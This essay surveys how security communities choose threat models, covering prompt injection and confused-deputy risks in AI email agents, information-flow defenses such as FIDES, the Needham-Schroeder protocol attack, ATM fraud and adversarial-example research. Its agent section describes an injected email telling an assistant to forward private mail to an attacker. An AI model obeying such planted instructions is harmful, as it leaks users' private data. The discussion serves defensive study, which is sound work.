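# How AI Security Communities Choose Threat Models and What They Miss

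## What is a threat model, and what does choosing one rule out?

A threat model is a statement of what a system's defenders want to protect, from whom, and what they assume the attacker wants, knows and can do. Engineers write threat models for operating systems, internet protocols and web standards, and more recently for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email or a web browser. No system can withstand every conceivable attacker, so every threat model excludes some, and even good work based on that model does not examine them.

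### The parts of a threat model

Assets are the things worth protecting. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, Shostack limits the term to things an attacker would want to read, alter or make unavailable, such as a database of customers' card numbers. He warns against treating the web server as an asset.

A threat model also needs an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lays out the usual scheme in machine-learning research, which covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Goals can be narrow. The makers of a malware detector, for example, may care a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless and hardly at all about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The paper advises assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, apart from small secrets that the defender can easily replace, such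 as an encryption key. Capabilities need limits because an attacker without them could directly change the numbers that make up the model, and no defense against deceptive inputs could prevent that.

A threat model also includes trust boundaries, the points where data or authority passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. For example, a stranger's message crosses a trust boundary when it enters an inbox. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) defines trust boundaries more narrowly, as places where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Microsoft's engineers draw them as dotted lines on a diagram of the system.

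The last part of a threat model is what it excludes. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a set of instructions for people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) say that a threat model should identify the threats of concern and explicitly rule others out of scope. In their own model of the internet, the attacker has nearly complete control of the network and can read, delete, alter or forge anything that travels over it, but the computers at either end are not compromised. They exclude compromised computers because defending a conversation when the attacker already controls one of the machines is "extraordinarily difficult", and they do not claim that such break-ins are rare. A protocol can therefore fully meet their standard and still offer little protection to a user whose laptop is already under someone else's control.

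A bug bounty rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and its rules specify which threats are in scope. *Publish your TM*, which argues for making threat models public, therefore counts those rules as a statement of a threat model.

### Stating assumptions and searching for threats

People use "threat model" in two senses, which Shostack distinguishes by the questions colleagues ask. A colleague who asks "What's your threat model?" wants to know your assumptions and requirements, while one who asks "Have you threat modeled that component?" wants to know whether anyone has searched its design for problems. That search is usually called threat modeling.

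Carlini and colleagues argued for stating assumptions after researchers had repeatedly published defenses for image classifiers and similar systems, only for others to show, often quickly, that the defenses did not work. They wrote that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it, and that without a threat model a claim of security is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If the inventors of a defense say only that it is robust, they can dismiss any successful attack as not the kind they had in mind. If readers take "robust" literally, an attacker can refute the claim by rewriting the model's parameters, which shows nothing useful about the defense.

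A stated threat model determines which attacks a defense must withstand and which attacks count as breaking it. Suppose the inventors of a defense claim that it withstands any change to an image up to size 1.5 on one measure of distance. Only a successful attack within that limit breaks the defense, but Carlini and colleagues still call work on attacks that are small on other measures important and useful, since it may show that the defense has limited value in practice. Testing a defense within its stated limits is demanding, because evaluators have to design attacks against that specific defense. Running old attacks built for other defenses proves very little.

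The search for threats starts from a design. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether the work was thorough enough. Analysts may begin from assets, from likely attackers or from the software itself. In Microsoft's method, they begin from the software, draw a diagram of it and check each element against a fixed set of threat categories called STRIDE. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, also bases the search on a diagram. It also calls for authors to record threats that their specification will not solve. These include external threats, which are outside its scope, and dependency threats, which come from the other technologies it relies on.

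A defense paper can meet everything Carlini and colleagues ask for even if nobody looked for other ways into the system. Their requirement makes a claim clear enough to test, but the claim may concern an attacker who hardly matters. Searching for other ways in may reveal the attacker who does matter without producing a testable guarantee. The Manifesto lists "Tendency to Overfocus", meaning too much attention to particular adversaries, assets or techniques, among the habits that spoil threat modeling.

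Four communities do most of the threat modeling for AI systems, and they tend to use the term differently. Academic machine-learning security researchers study how attackers deceive, corrupt or extract information from models, and they mostly use "threat model" to mean a set of stated assumptions. Application security practitioners look for flaws in the software that organizations build and run, and they mostly use the term to mean a search of a design for those flaws. AI developers train models or build agents on top of them, and publish research on their own defenses. Government and standards bodies issue definitions, guidance and rules for specifications, which give the other three a common vocabulary.

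### Agents, prompt injection and the confused deputy

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly. The software processes each output, for instance by calling a function the model selected, and puts the result into the next prompt. A request to find an invoice and reply to its sender might take several passes through this loop. On each pass, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any tool results as a single run of text.

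Prompt injection exploits that mixture. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem.

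In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text in a web page, document or email that the model will later read, and the user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. Its main change was to the threat model, since earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. With a third party as the attacker, the same weakness could be used to reach other people's data, not just to misuse one's own chatbot.

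Security engineers had met a related problem decades earlier. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. It would also write debugging output to any file the user named. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

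Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct when it was written, but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy proposed using a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have had to supply a token for the billing file, and didn't have one.

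A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority gets to act on their behalf. An agent that reads email from strangers while holding its owner's permissions closely fits this description. David C argues that engineers can fix the classical version, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a confused model can do.

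### One email assistant, two threat models

The table sets out two reasonable threat models for the same hypothetical assistant. The assistant reads a user's messages, searches the user's files with a tool written by an outside company, and sends replies.

| | Malicious sender | Flawed third-party component |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Private mail and files; the power to send mail in the user's name | The same |
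| Attacker | Anyone who can email the user | Someone who planted a flaw in the file-search tool, or found one |
| Goal | Obtain private information | The same |
| Knowledge | The user's address | How the tool works inside |
| Abilities | Writes the content of incoming mail | Makes the tool's own code misbehave |
| Main trust boundary | Between incoming mail and the model | Between the tool and the rest of the system |
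| Out of scope | Break-ins to the account, server or device; faults in the tools | Deceptive text in messages |

Some published threat models closely resemble the malicious-sender model. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), the attacker knows only the victim's address and controls only the content of an email. The attacker does not compromise the device, the password, the mail server or the software running the agent. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test of attacks on agents with persistent memory, uses a simulated email assistant. Its attacker controls the sender line, subject and body of incoming mail, but cannot impersonate the user or alter messages from legitimate contacts in transit.

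A strong defense exists for this case. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels all the data an agent handles. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

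In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to summarize recent mail about a project and send the summary to a manager. One message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward private mail to an outside address. FIDES labels the user's request as trusted and the attacker's message as untrusted. Once the model has read that message, its next proposals also count as untrusted. Before any tool runs, ordinary program code compares the labels with a policy. FIDES can also keep untrusted text out of the model's context until the task requires it.

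*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that suffice in most practical settings. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. The permitted-flow rule allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. Forwarding private mail to the attacker violates both rules. The permitted-flow rule still allows the summary to be sent, as long as the manager may read everything it was based on.

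The check works even if the attacker's message completely fools the model, because the model takes no part in it. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. With the policy checks switched off, practical attacks succeeded against every design they compared, including FIDES. If the labels and policies are right, this is a sound defense against the malicious sender.

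Suppose instead that the sender is harmless and the flaw is in the file-search tool. The user asks for a contract. The policy check correctly allows the search, because the request is trusted and the task requires it. FIDES has no labels to compare inside the tool, so it cannot check what the tool's code does with the files it opens. The flaw can expose those files even if the model never reads any malicious text. Kolluri and colleagues state that this line of work trusts the user, the planning model and the tool implementations, which puts the flaw outside the threat model. Under the rule that Carlini and colleagues proposed, someone who demonstrated it would not have broken the defense, even though the user's files would be just as exposed.

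Where designers draw the trust boundary determines which attacks a defense covers. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) puts the language model outside the boundary and checks every call it proposes, down to the account number or amount, against rules written by a human operator. The same checks apply whether a bad call comes from an injected email or from a model that someone tampered with before the developer installed it. Costa and colleagues trust the model, so they exclude the tampered model from their scope. But Mellafe Zuvic keeps the tools inside the boundary and assumes an attacker who "controls content, not code", so the faulty file-search tool is also out of scope here.

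The omitted risk is plausible. NIST points out that AI is software and so inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain, including reliance on third-party code, and that plugins from outside developers add new dependencies. The usual remedies, such as checking where a component came from and scanning it for known flaws, address the second column of the table but don't protect against a hostile email. NIST calls all of these supply-chain risks critical but limits its taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical and data-based properties of machine learning, which excludes attacks that exploit an ordinary bug in a file-search tool.

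## How did earlier security communities choose their threat models, and what did they miss?

Security communities were choosing which attackers to ignore long before anyone built an AI agent. Three early groups made choices for reasons that made sense at the time. In the 1970s, the US military built a research program around the malicious user of a shared computer. Protocol researchers assumed an attacker who controls the network but cannot break a cipher, and the designers of cash machines prepared for criminals with the skills of an intelligence agency.

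### The malicious user of a shared computer

The US Defense Department used to protect a computer that held secrets by locking it away and controlling who came near it. Time-sharing undermined that approach because it let many people at distant terminals use one machine at once. In 1967, as the government bought more of these machines, officials asked the department's research agency, ARPA, to form a task force. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired it, and its members came from the National Security Agency, the CIA, IBM, MIT and several defense contractors. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) set out their conclusions. The department kept the report classified until 1975, so most of industry had no access to it.

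The task force considered attackers who tapped communication lines or recorded the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, people working inside the organization, and legitimate users trying to reach files they had no right to see. It also considered accidents, such as a fault that mixes one user's data with another's. It set aside physical assaults, for example by a mob, and mostly left out matters that existing military rules already covered, such as the storage of printouts and tapes. It recognized that companies had similar problems with their confidential data, but directly addressed only classified information.

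Ware's report also argued that a system is harder to secure when its users can do more. Users who can only run ready-made queries have few ways to cause trouble, but those who can write programs in any language have close control over the machine. Operating systems were already too large and complex to test exhaustively, so a clever user might find a gap the designers had not considered.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972) is the report of a panel that the US Air Force paid to plan its computer security research. Anderson had served on Ware's technical panel, but the new panel thought the criteria in Ware's report were necessary but not sufficient, and that publishing them may even have had a negative effect. The new panel concentrated on one threat, the malicious user.

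Most military systems at the time were closed, meaning every user held a clearance for the most secret information on the machine. This removed the threat from insiders "by definition", as Anderson put it. The Air Force now wanted people with different clearances, or none, to share a machine and write their own programs on it. A hostile user of such a system is already past the guards and can try to write a program that takes over the operating system. Manufacturers had not prepared for this because they assumed that any violation would be an accident. A deliberate attack seemed unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of their customers were. Tiger teams, groups that try to break into a system to test it, had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of.

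The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether it has permission. The permissions form a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can change it, its decisions are worthless.
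- It must always be invoked. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, was insecure. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But most of the operating system, which programs relied on for tasks such as input and output, ran with that check suspended. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

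The Air Force had a financial reason to fund this work. It was running separate computers for separate jobs and clearing every user to the highest level, and Anderson estimated that the research might cut the cost of operating its classified systems by 20 to 40 percent. The approach also offered a way to certify a system. A tiger team's failure to break in is weak evidence of security, since a better team might succeed. With a reference monitor, analysts could hope to prove that a model was secure and then show that the finished system matched it. Anderson also liked that the principles were simple and applied to many different situations.

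The report lists what the principles do not cover. A reference monitor depends on other measures to identify users, guard the building and protect communication lines, and it assumes that the hardware works. The panel believed that existing techniques could handle most of this. It knew much less about networks, where computers tended to trust each other's messages without good reason, and left them for exploratory research. The panel also worried that a programmer might plant a secret way into the software, much like the flawed file-search tool in the previous section. A monitor cannot defend against a flaw in its own code, so the panel wanted cleared staff to write that code in a secure setting.

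A reference monitor also enforces whatever permissions its table contains, even if they are wrong. Even a perfect one would have let the compiler in Hardy's story overwrite the billing records, because the compiler had permission to write there. AI agents, which researchers now judge by Anderson's three requirements, have the same problem.

### An attacker who controls the network

Two computers on a network need a way to verify each other's identity. Needham and Schroeder (1978) proposed several protocols for this in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*. They assumed that an intruder could put a computer on every communication path and copy, alter, replay or forge messages. They admitted that this might seem extreme, but thought that no weaker assumption was safe. They also assumed that nobody could work out the keys and that each party had a secure computer.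 In a *Keynote Address* (1999), Needham recalled a further assumption, that the parties themselves would behave properly.

One of the protocols uses public-key encryption. Each user has a public key, which anyone can look up, and a secret key. Only the holder of the secret key can read a message encrypted with the matching public key. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that a user generates for a single conversation. If Alice wants to talk to Bob, they exchange seven messages:

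1. Alice asks a key server for Bob's public key.
2. The server replies with the key and Bob's name, encrypted with the server's own secret key so that Alice can tell who sent them.
3. Alice makes up a nonce and sends it to Bob with her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
4. Bob asks the server for Alice's public key.
5. The server sends it, protected in the same way.
6. Bob makes up his own nonce and sends both nonces to Alice, encrypted with Alice's public key.
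7. Alice sends Bob's nonce back to him, encrypted with his public key.

Only Bob can read message 3, so when Alice sees her nonce again in message 6, she concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob concludes from message 7 that he is talking to Alice, because only she can read message 6. Needham and Schroeder did not claim to have proved this. They warned that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors" that normal use would probably not reveal, and they asked other researchers to develop ways to verify them.

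Dolev and Yao took up that problem at Stanford in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), with funding from ARPA and the National Science Foundation. Their attacker can obtain any message on the network, start a conversation with any user and receive messages from any user. But they assume that nobody can read an encrypted message without the right secret key or tamper with the directory of public keys.

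One of their examples shows how easily intuition fails. Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with his public key, and Bob confirms receipt by sending it back encrypted with the public key of the apparent sender. An attacker can intercept Alice's message and replace her name with their own, and Bob will then send them the secret in a form they can read. Putting Alice's name inside the encrypted part prevents this. But if the designers try to make the protocol safer by also encrypting the secret before adding the name, an attacker can break it again.

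Because their model allowed so few operations, Dolev and Yao could prove results about whole families of protocols. They proved that a protocol in the simplest family, where the parties only encrypt and decrypt, is secure exactly when it meets two conditions. The messages must always carry a layer of encryption with one of the two parties' public keys, and anyone who applies their own secret key while composing a reply must also apply their own public key. By this test, a scheme proposed by Diffie and Hellman, who had originated public-key encryption, was insecure. For protocols that also attach names to messages, Dolev and Yao gave an efficient procedure for deciding whether they are secure.

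These results concerned only whether an attacker can learn a secret message. They did not cover protocols that use nonces to establish who is communicating, such as the one Needham and Schroeder designed in 1978. Dolev and Yao had made their attacker a legitimate user of the network in 1983. Twelve years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how such a user could attack the 1978 protocol.

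Lowe assumed that everyone already had the right public keys, which leaves only messages 3, 6 and 7. The intruder, called Ivan here, is an ordinary user with his own keys, and Alice has chosen to start a conversation with him. Ivan uses that conversation to run a second one with Bob, in which he pretends to be Alice.

| Step | Sender and recipient | Content | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Ivan | Alice's nonce and name, encrypted for Ivan | Alice and Ivan |
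| 2 | Ivan, posing as Alice, to Bob | Alice's nonce and name, encrypted for Bob | Fake Alice and Bob |
| 3 | Bob to Alice, but Ivan intercepts it | Alice's nonce and Bob's nonce, encrypted for Alice | Fake Alice and Bob |
| 4 | Ivan to Alice | The message from step 3, which Ivan cannot read | Alice and Ivan |
| 5 | Alice to Ivan | Bob's nonce, encrypted for Ivan | Alice and Ivan |
| 6 | Ivan, posing as Alice, to Bob | Bob's nonce, encrypted for Bob | Fake Alice and Bob |

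In step 5, Alice decrypts Bob's nonce and passes it to Ivan because she thinks it is Ivan's. Bob then believes that Alice has opened a session with him, although she never tried to contact him. Lowe pointed out that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can include the two nonces in a request to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. A small change, adding Bob's name to the encrypted part of message 6, prevents this because Alice is expecting Ivan's name and rejects the message that Ivan forwards.

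Ivan never breaks the encryption, and Alice follows the rules. The attack works because a legitimate user misbehaves, which Needham and Schroeder assumed would not happen. Whether Lowe broke their protocol depends on the threat model. Anderson and Bond make a similar point about a weakness in one of the original Needham-Schroeder protocols, in which only one party can be sure that a key is new. They don't think this was necessarily an attack, because the inventors had claimed only to protect "honest insiders from dishonest outsiders". But a bank can hardly assume that all its customers are honest, so Lowe's threat model was more useful for the applications people had in mind by 1995.

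Lowe then searched for attacks by computer in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996). FDR is a program that checks whether every sequence of events in a model of a system meets a specification. Lowe modeled Alice, Bob and an intruder who could overhear, intercept, replay and forge messages, and FDR found the attack. It found no attack on the repaired protocol in a small system with one initiator and one responder. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. The original protocol had gone unbroken for 17 years, and someone had published an incorrect proof of it in that time.

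### The wrong criminals at the cash machine

Banks were the largest users of cryptography after governments, mainly because they needed to protect cash machines. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) compared the attacks that designers had prepared for with the frauds that took place. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge researcher, did the work in 1992 as an expert for customers who were suing British banks over disputed withdrawals. In a 2015 talk, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, he recalled that 2,000 people had sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds.

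The designers worried most about secret keys. In the usual system, a bank encrypted the customer's account number with a secret "PIN key" and took four digits of the result as the basis of the PIN. Anyone who obtained that key could forge a card for any customer. Banks were supposed to keep their keys in a security module, which Anderson describes as "basically a PC in a safe", so that their own programmers never saw an unencrypted key or PIN. The goal was to ensure that systematic fraud would require at least two bank employees to work together.

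Most of the frauds Anderson found needed much less skill. A bank clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The customer complained, but the bank did not believe her, and the theft came to light only when the clerk confessed. Another bank had required two people to control unissued cards and PINs. It dropped the rule to save money, and its losses rose tenfold. Thieves who intercepted cards in the post accounted for about 30 percent of all UK payment card losses.

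Outsiders profited from careless design too. Some banks printed full account numbers on receipts, which customers often threw away. In New York, a former cash-machine technician exploited this to steal more than $80,000, and two men in England later used the same weakness. Another bank printed the code for a test function in its branch manual, and three years later thieves began using the code to make machines pay out. One small institution gave every customer the same PIN through a programming error.

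Anderson also listed many technical weaknesses in the banks' encryption, including weak keys, homemade ciphers and backdoors in security modules. The equipment industry worried most about this kind of threat and designed its products to prevent it. Only two of the cases in that part of his survey led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as implementation failures.

Sales figures for security modules make it less likely that technical attacks were rare because the defenses against them worked. At least 1,000 American banks in the Visa and Mastercard networks processed their own transactions, but only 300 of these processing centers had bought security modules by late 1990. Many banks therefore lacked the recommended protection, and criminals still mostly used easier methods to steal.

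Anderson's survey has limits as evidence. He was working for one side in a lawsuit, and he drew on interviews with former bank staff and criminals, statements from victims and published reports, not a representative sample. He found that most frauds came from errors and bad management, but he could not give a reliable percentage. Official figures were not much better. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. Under pressure from the lawsuit, that estimate rose in stages to 1 in 34,000. Anderson's best guess was 1 in 10,000, which would mean that about one in four customers who used a machine weekly for 50 years would have a problem.

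Anderson called the industry's threat model "completely wrong" and traced it to the 1970s, when banks needed cryptographers and companies hired them from government. These cryptographers brought the military's emphasis on secrecy with them, and keeping the PIN secret became the basis of both the technical design and the banks' legal position. By the 1980s the whole industry shared this view, and conferences and published papers reinforced it. Designers concentrated on what could happen and gave too little attention to what was likely. They also assumed that banks had staff who could install complicated products correctly, and they barely considered how a bank and a customer could settle a dispute fairly.

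British banks had little reason to find out that they were wrong, because they denied that their systems could be at fault and blamed customers. They argued that a real security flaw would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country. Most took place near the customer's home or work, so the banks put them down to carelessness, but thefts by local bank staff would produce the same pattern. In 1985 a teenage girl was convicted of stealing £40 from her father after her lawyers advised her to plead guilty. It later emerged that the bank had made a clerical error. American banks, by contrast, had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was lying, and Anderson thought this rule had encouraged better security.

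### The case for narrow models

These models were easier to analyze because they were narrow. To prove that a system resists every attack, researchers need a complete list of what the attacker can do. Ware's task force described many kinds of weakness, from wiretaps to disloyal staff, but nobody could show that its list was complete. Dolev and Yao gave their attacker a few precise abilities, which allowed them to prove theorems about whole families of protocols. Lowe's computer search was possible for the same reason.

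Precise assumptions also let researchers build on each other's work. Lowe could keep the 1978 protocol and most of its inventors' assumptions, and ask what would happen if one user were dishonest. Lowe's results still depended on perfect encryption, an assumption that Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner later addressed in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (2008). They built a set of idealized cryptographic operations that researchers could use much like the Dolev-Yao model, along with a real implementation that they proved secure against active attackers. They then used this work to prove Lowe's repaired protocol secure. The Hebrew University's research database lists 4,812 citations of Dolev and Yao's paper.

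The banking industry also had a stable, shared threat model, but it didn't make the same kind of progress. I think the main difference is that anyone could check an attack on a published protocol, while banks kept their failures secret.

Anderson compared cryptography with aviation, where investigators publish the causes of every crash and pilots learn from them. Cryptography had no such system because its main users were governments that hid their mistakes.

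A proof about one component can also make people careless about the rest of the system. By the early 1990s, American and European schemes for certifying secure products favored small, verified kernels, the approach the Air Force panel had recommended. Anderson cites a survey of US defense organizations that found few if any working systems used these trusted components effectively. Designers often picked a certified class of component and copied its description into their specification without working out what their own system needed.

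Anderson wanted designers to borrow from the engineering of safety-critical systems such as aircraft. A specification would list every way the system could fail, including every relevant incident on record, and explain how the design deals with each one. Testers would then check that people with ordinary skills could operate it safely. As far as he knew in 1993, nobody had even tried to list the failures of commercial cryptographic products. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created the STRIDE categories in 1999, as Shostack + Associates' *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* records.

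Past incidents are an incomplete guide to future attacks, however. In many countries, cash machine losses stayed low for years while organized crime ignored the machines, then rose dramatically once criminals took an interest. Anderson also cited an estimate that finding one of the keys that protect traffic between banks would take about £30,000 of specialist computer time, which organized criminals could afford. He knew of no gang that had done it but advised banks and their suppliers to work out how they would respond.

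## What happened when machine-learning security settled on small perturbations?

In the 2010s, researchers who studied attacks on machine learning settled on a standard attacker. This attacker makes a tiny change, or perturbation, to an image so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "cat" or "stop sign") gives it the wrong label. The machine-learning attacker came from a paper that had nothing to do with crime and was about how neural networks learn, whereas the designers of cash machines had taken their attacker from military cryptography.

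### A discovery about neural networks

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested the common assumption that if an image classifier does well on new images, it will give the same answer for two images that look identical. The team took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate search that follows the gradient, which shows how the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker.

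The search worked on every image and network tested. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading classifier, labeled every altered photograph an ostrich, although people could hardly see the changes.

Random changes did much less damage. When the team added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a classifier still got about half of them right. Changes the team designed for a particular network were more than ten times smaller but reduced its accuracy to zero.

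The altered images also fooled other networks. In one test, images the team had designed for one network caused errors 20 percent of the time in a second, smaller network. A larger amount of random noise caused no errors.

Szegedy and colleagues called these images adversarial examples, but they were interested in what the images revealed about learning. They also trained a small network partly on adversarial examples, and it misread fewer than 1.2 percent of new handwritten digits, compared with 1.6 percent for a similar network with ordinary training. A follow-up paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), concluded that even very accurate classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels.

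### The standard game

Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that produces an error. Later researchers mostly fixed a maximum size in advance and asked whether any change within that limit produces an error. This became the standard game. The attacker receives an image x with the correct label y and chooses a change d. If f is the classifier, the attacker wins when

‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ y.

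The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change as a single number, and ε is the largest size the rules allow. Researchers use several norms. One measures the largest change to any single pixel, another counts how many pixels changed, and a third combines all the changes into an overall distance. A typical limit lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers play the game on many test images and report how often the classifier still gives the right label.

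The small-perturbation problem can be stated in one line, and a researcher can work on it with a public collection of images and no knowledge of how a bank or an email provider works. Normally someone has to label each new image before anyone can score a classifier on it. An image with only a tiny change should keep its original label, so a computer can create and mark any number of tests. Researchers can also compare the scores of two defenses tested on the same images with the same limit on the size of the change, and they can state for each defense the kind of falsifiable claim that Carlini and colleagues later asked for.

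According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), the 2014 paper offered the game as a toy problem, intended to be easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, well over fifty papers on defenses had used essentially the same rules, and many presented small perturbations as a serious danger to real products.

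The scores were less reliable than they looked. Finding the worst possible change is NP-hard in general, which means no known efficient method always works. Researchers therefore test a defense against a particular attack and report how often the attack fails, so a weak attack makes the defense look strong. By the time Gilmer and colleagues wrote their paper, three follow-up papers had together shown that 18 defenses were weaker than originally reported.

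### Attackers with more freedom

Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on both of the early papers, asked which real attackers would have to follow these rules. They objected to papers that claimed to improve security without describing a system that anyone might attack in this way, but not to studying small perturbations to understand neural networks. They sorted attackers into five groups by their action space, meaning what they are free to submit.

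| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past both cameras and guards |
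| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or does a certain job | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

The illegal stream shows why the first two rows differ. A pirate wants to show a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid for it, and an automated system searches for copies. The pirate has to alter the video enough to get past the system, but has no reason to hide the changes from viewers. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping or a large border as long as they can follow the fight. Real pirates already make such large, obvious changes, and a defense against invisible changes would not stop them.

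The standard game is closest to the first row, the only row for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example. Attackers would often benefit from being harder to notice, but an attacker who couldn't make an invisible change could make a visible one instead.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" examined the examples that other papers had used to justify studying small perturbations. The most common was a stop sign with subtle alterations that cause a self-driving car to misread it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works on every car. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Malware is another poor fit, because attackers write the whole program and can change it however they like, provided it still works.

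Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. If every pixel in a photograph moves one place to the left, hardly anyone will see the difference, but the change is large by any of the usual norms. Two altered images can be equally far from the original by the same norm even though one looks almost perfect and the other is obviously damaged.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how much the limit on perturbation size mattered, using what was then the best defense for classifiers of handwritten digits. Its inventors had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and many researchers had failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues removed the limit, which had excluded most of what an attacker could do, and required only that people could still recognize the digit. Changes to the background alone then defeated the defense every time. Drawing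 a random line across the image required no knowledge of the classifier and succeeded after a median of six attempts.

An attacker might only need to submit ordinary, unaltered images and wait for the classifier to make a mistake. The paper calls this the test set attack. Many defenses against small perturbations made it easier because they caused more mistakes on ordinary images. Most of the team thought such a defense should count as making a system less secure.

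Goodfellow disagreed in the same paper. He argued that security depends on whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it against many models. Small perturbations can produce such errors even if errors are rare overall. He wanted designers to weigh ordinary errors against attacks by estimating how often an attacker would be present. One defense caused extra ordinary errors, which were worth accepting only if attackers who followed the rules of the game were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

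Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers to start from a real system and the attacks people already make on it, or to drop the security justification and present their work as a study of machine learning. They pointed out that older research on spam filters and malware detectors had often started from real attacks. One group had noticed that spammers misspell words to get past filters, so it built a filter that could handle the misspellings. Researchers studying small perturbations mostly worked without close links to this older research.

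Catherine Olsson made a similar distinction in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). An unsolved research problem can deserve attention because it reveals a flaw in current methods, even if no criminal would exploit it, while a real-world threat model has to describe what someone would actually do. Olsson thought that adversarial examples were well worth studying, but that most explanations of why they are worrying were "overly literal". They prove that classifiers sometimes make obvious mistakes, so any system whose safety depends on a classifier never making them is unsafe, whether or not an attacker would bother with invisible changes.

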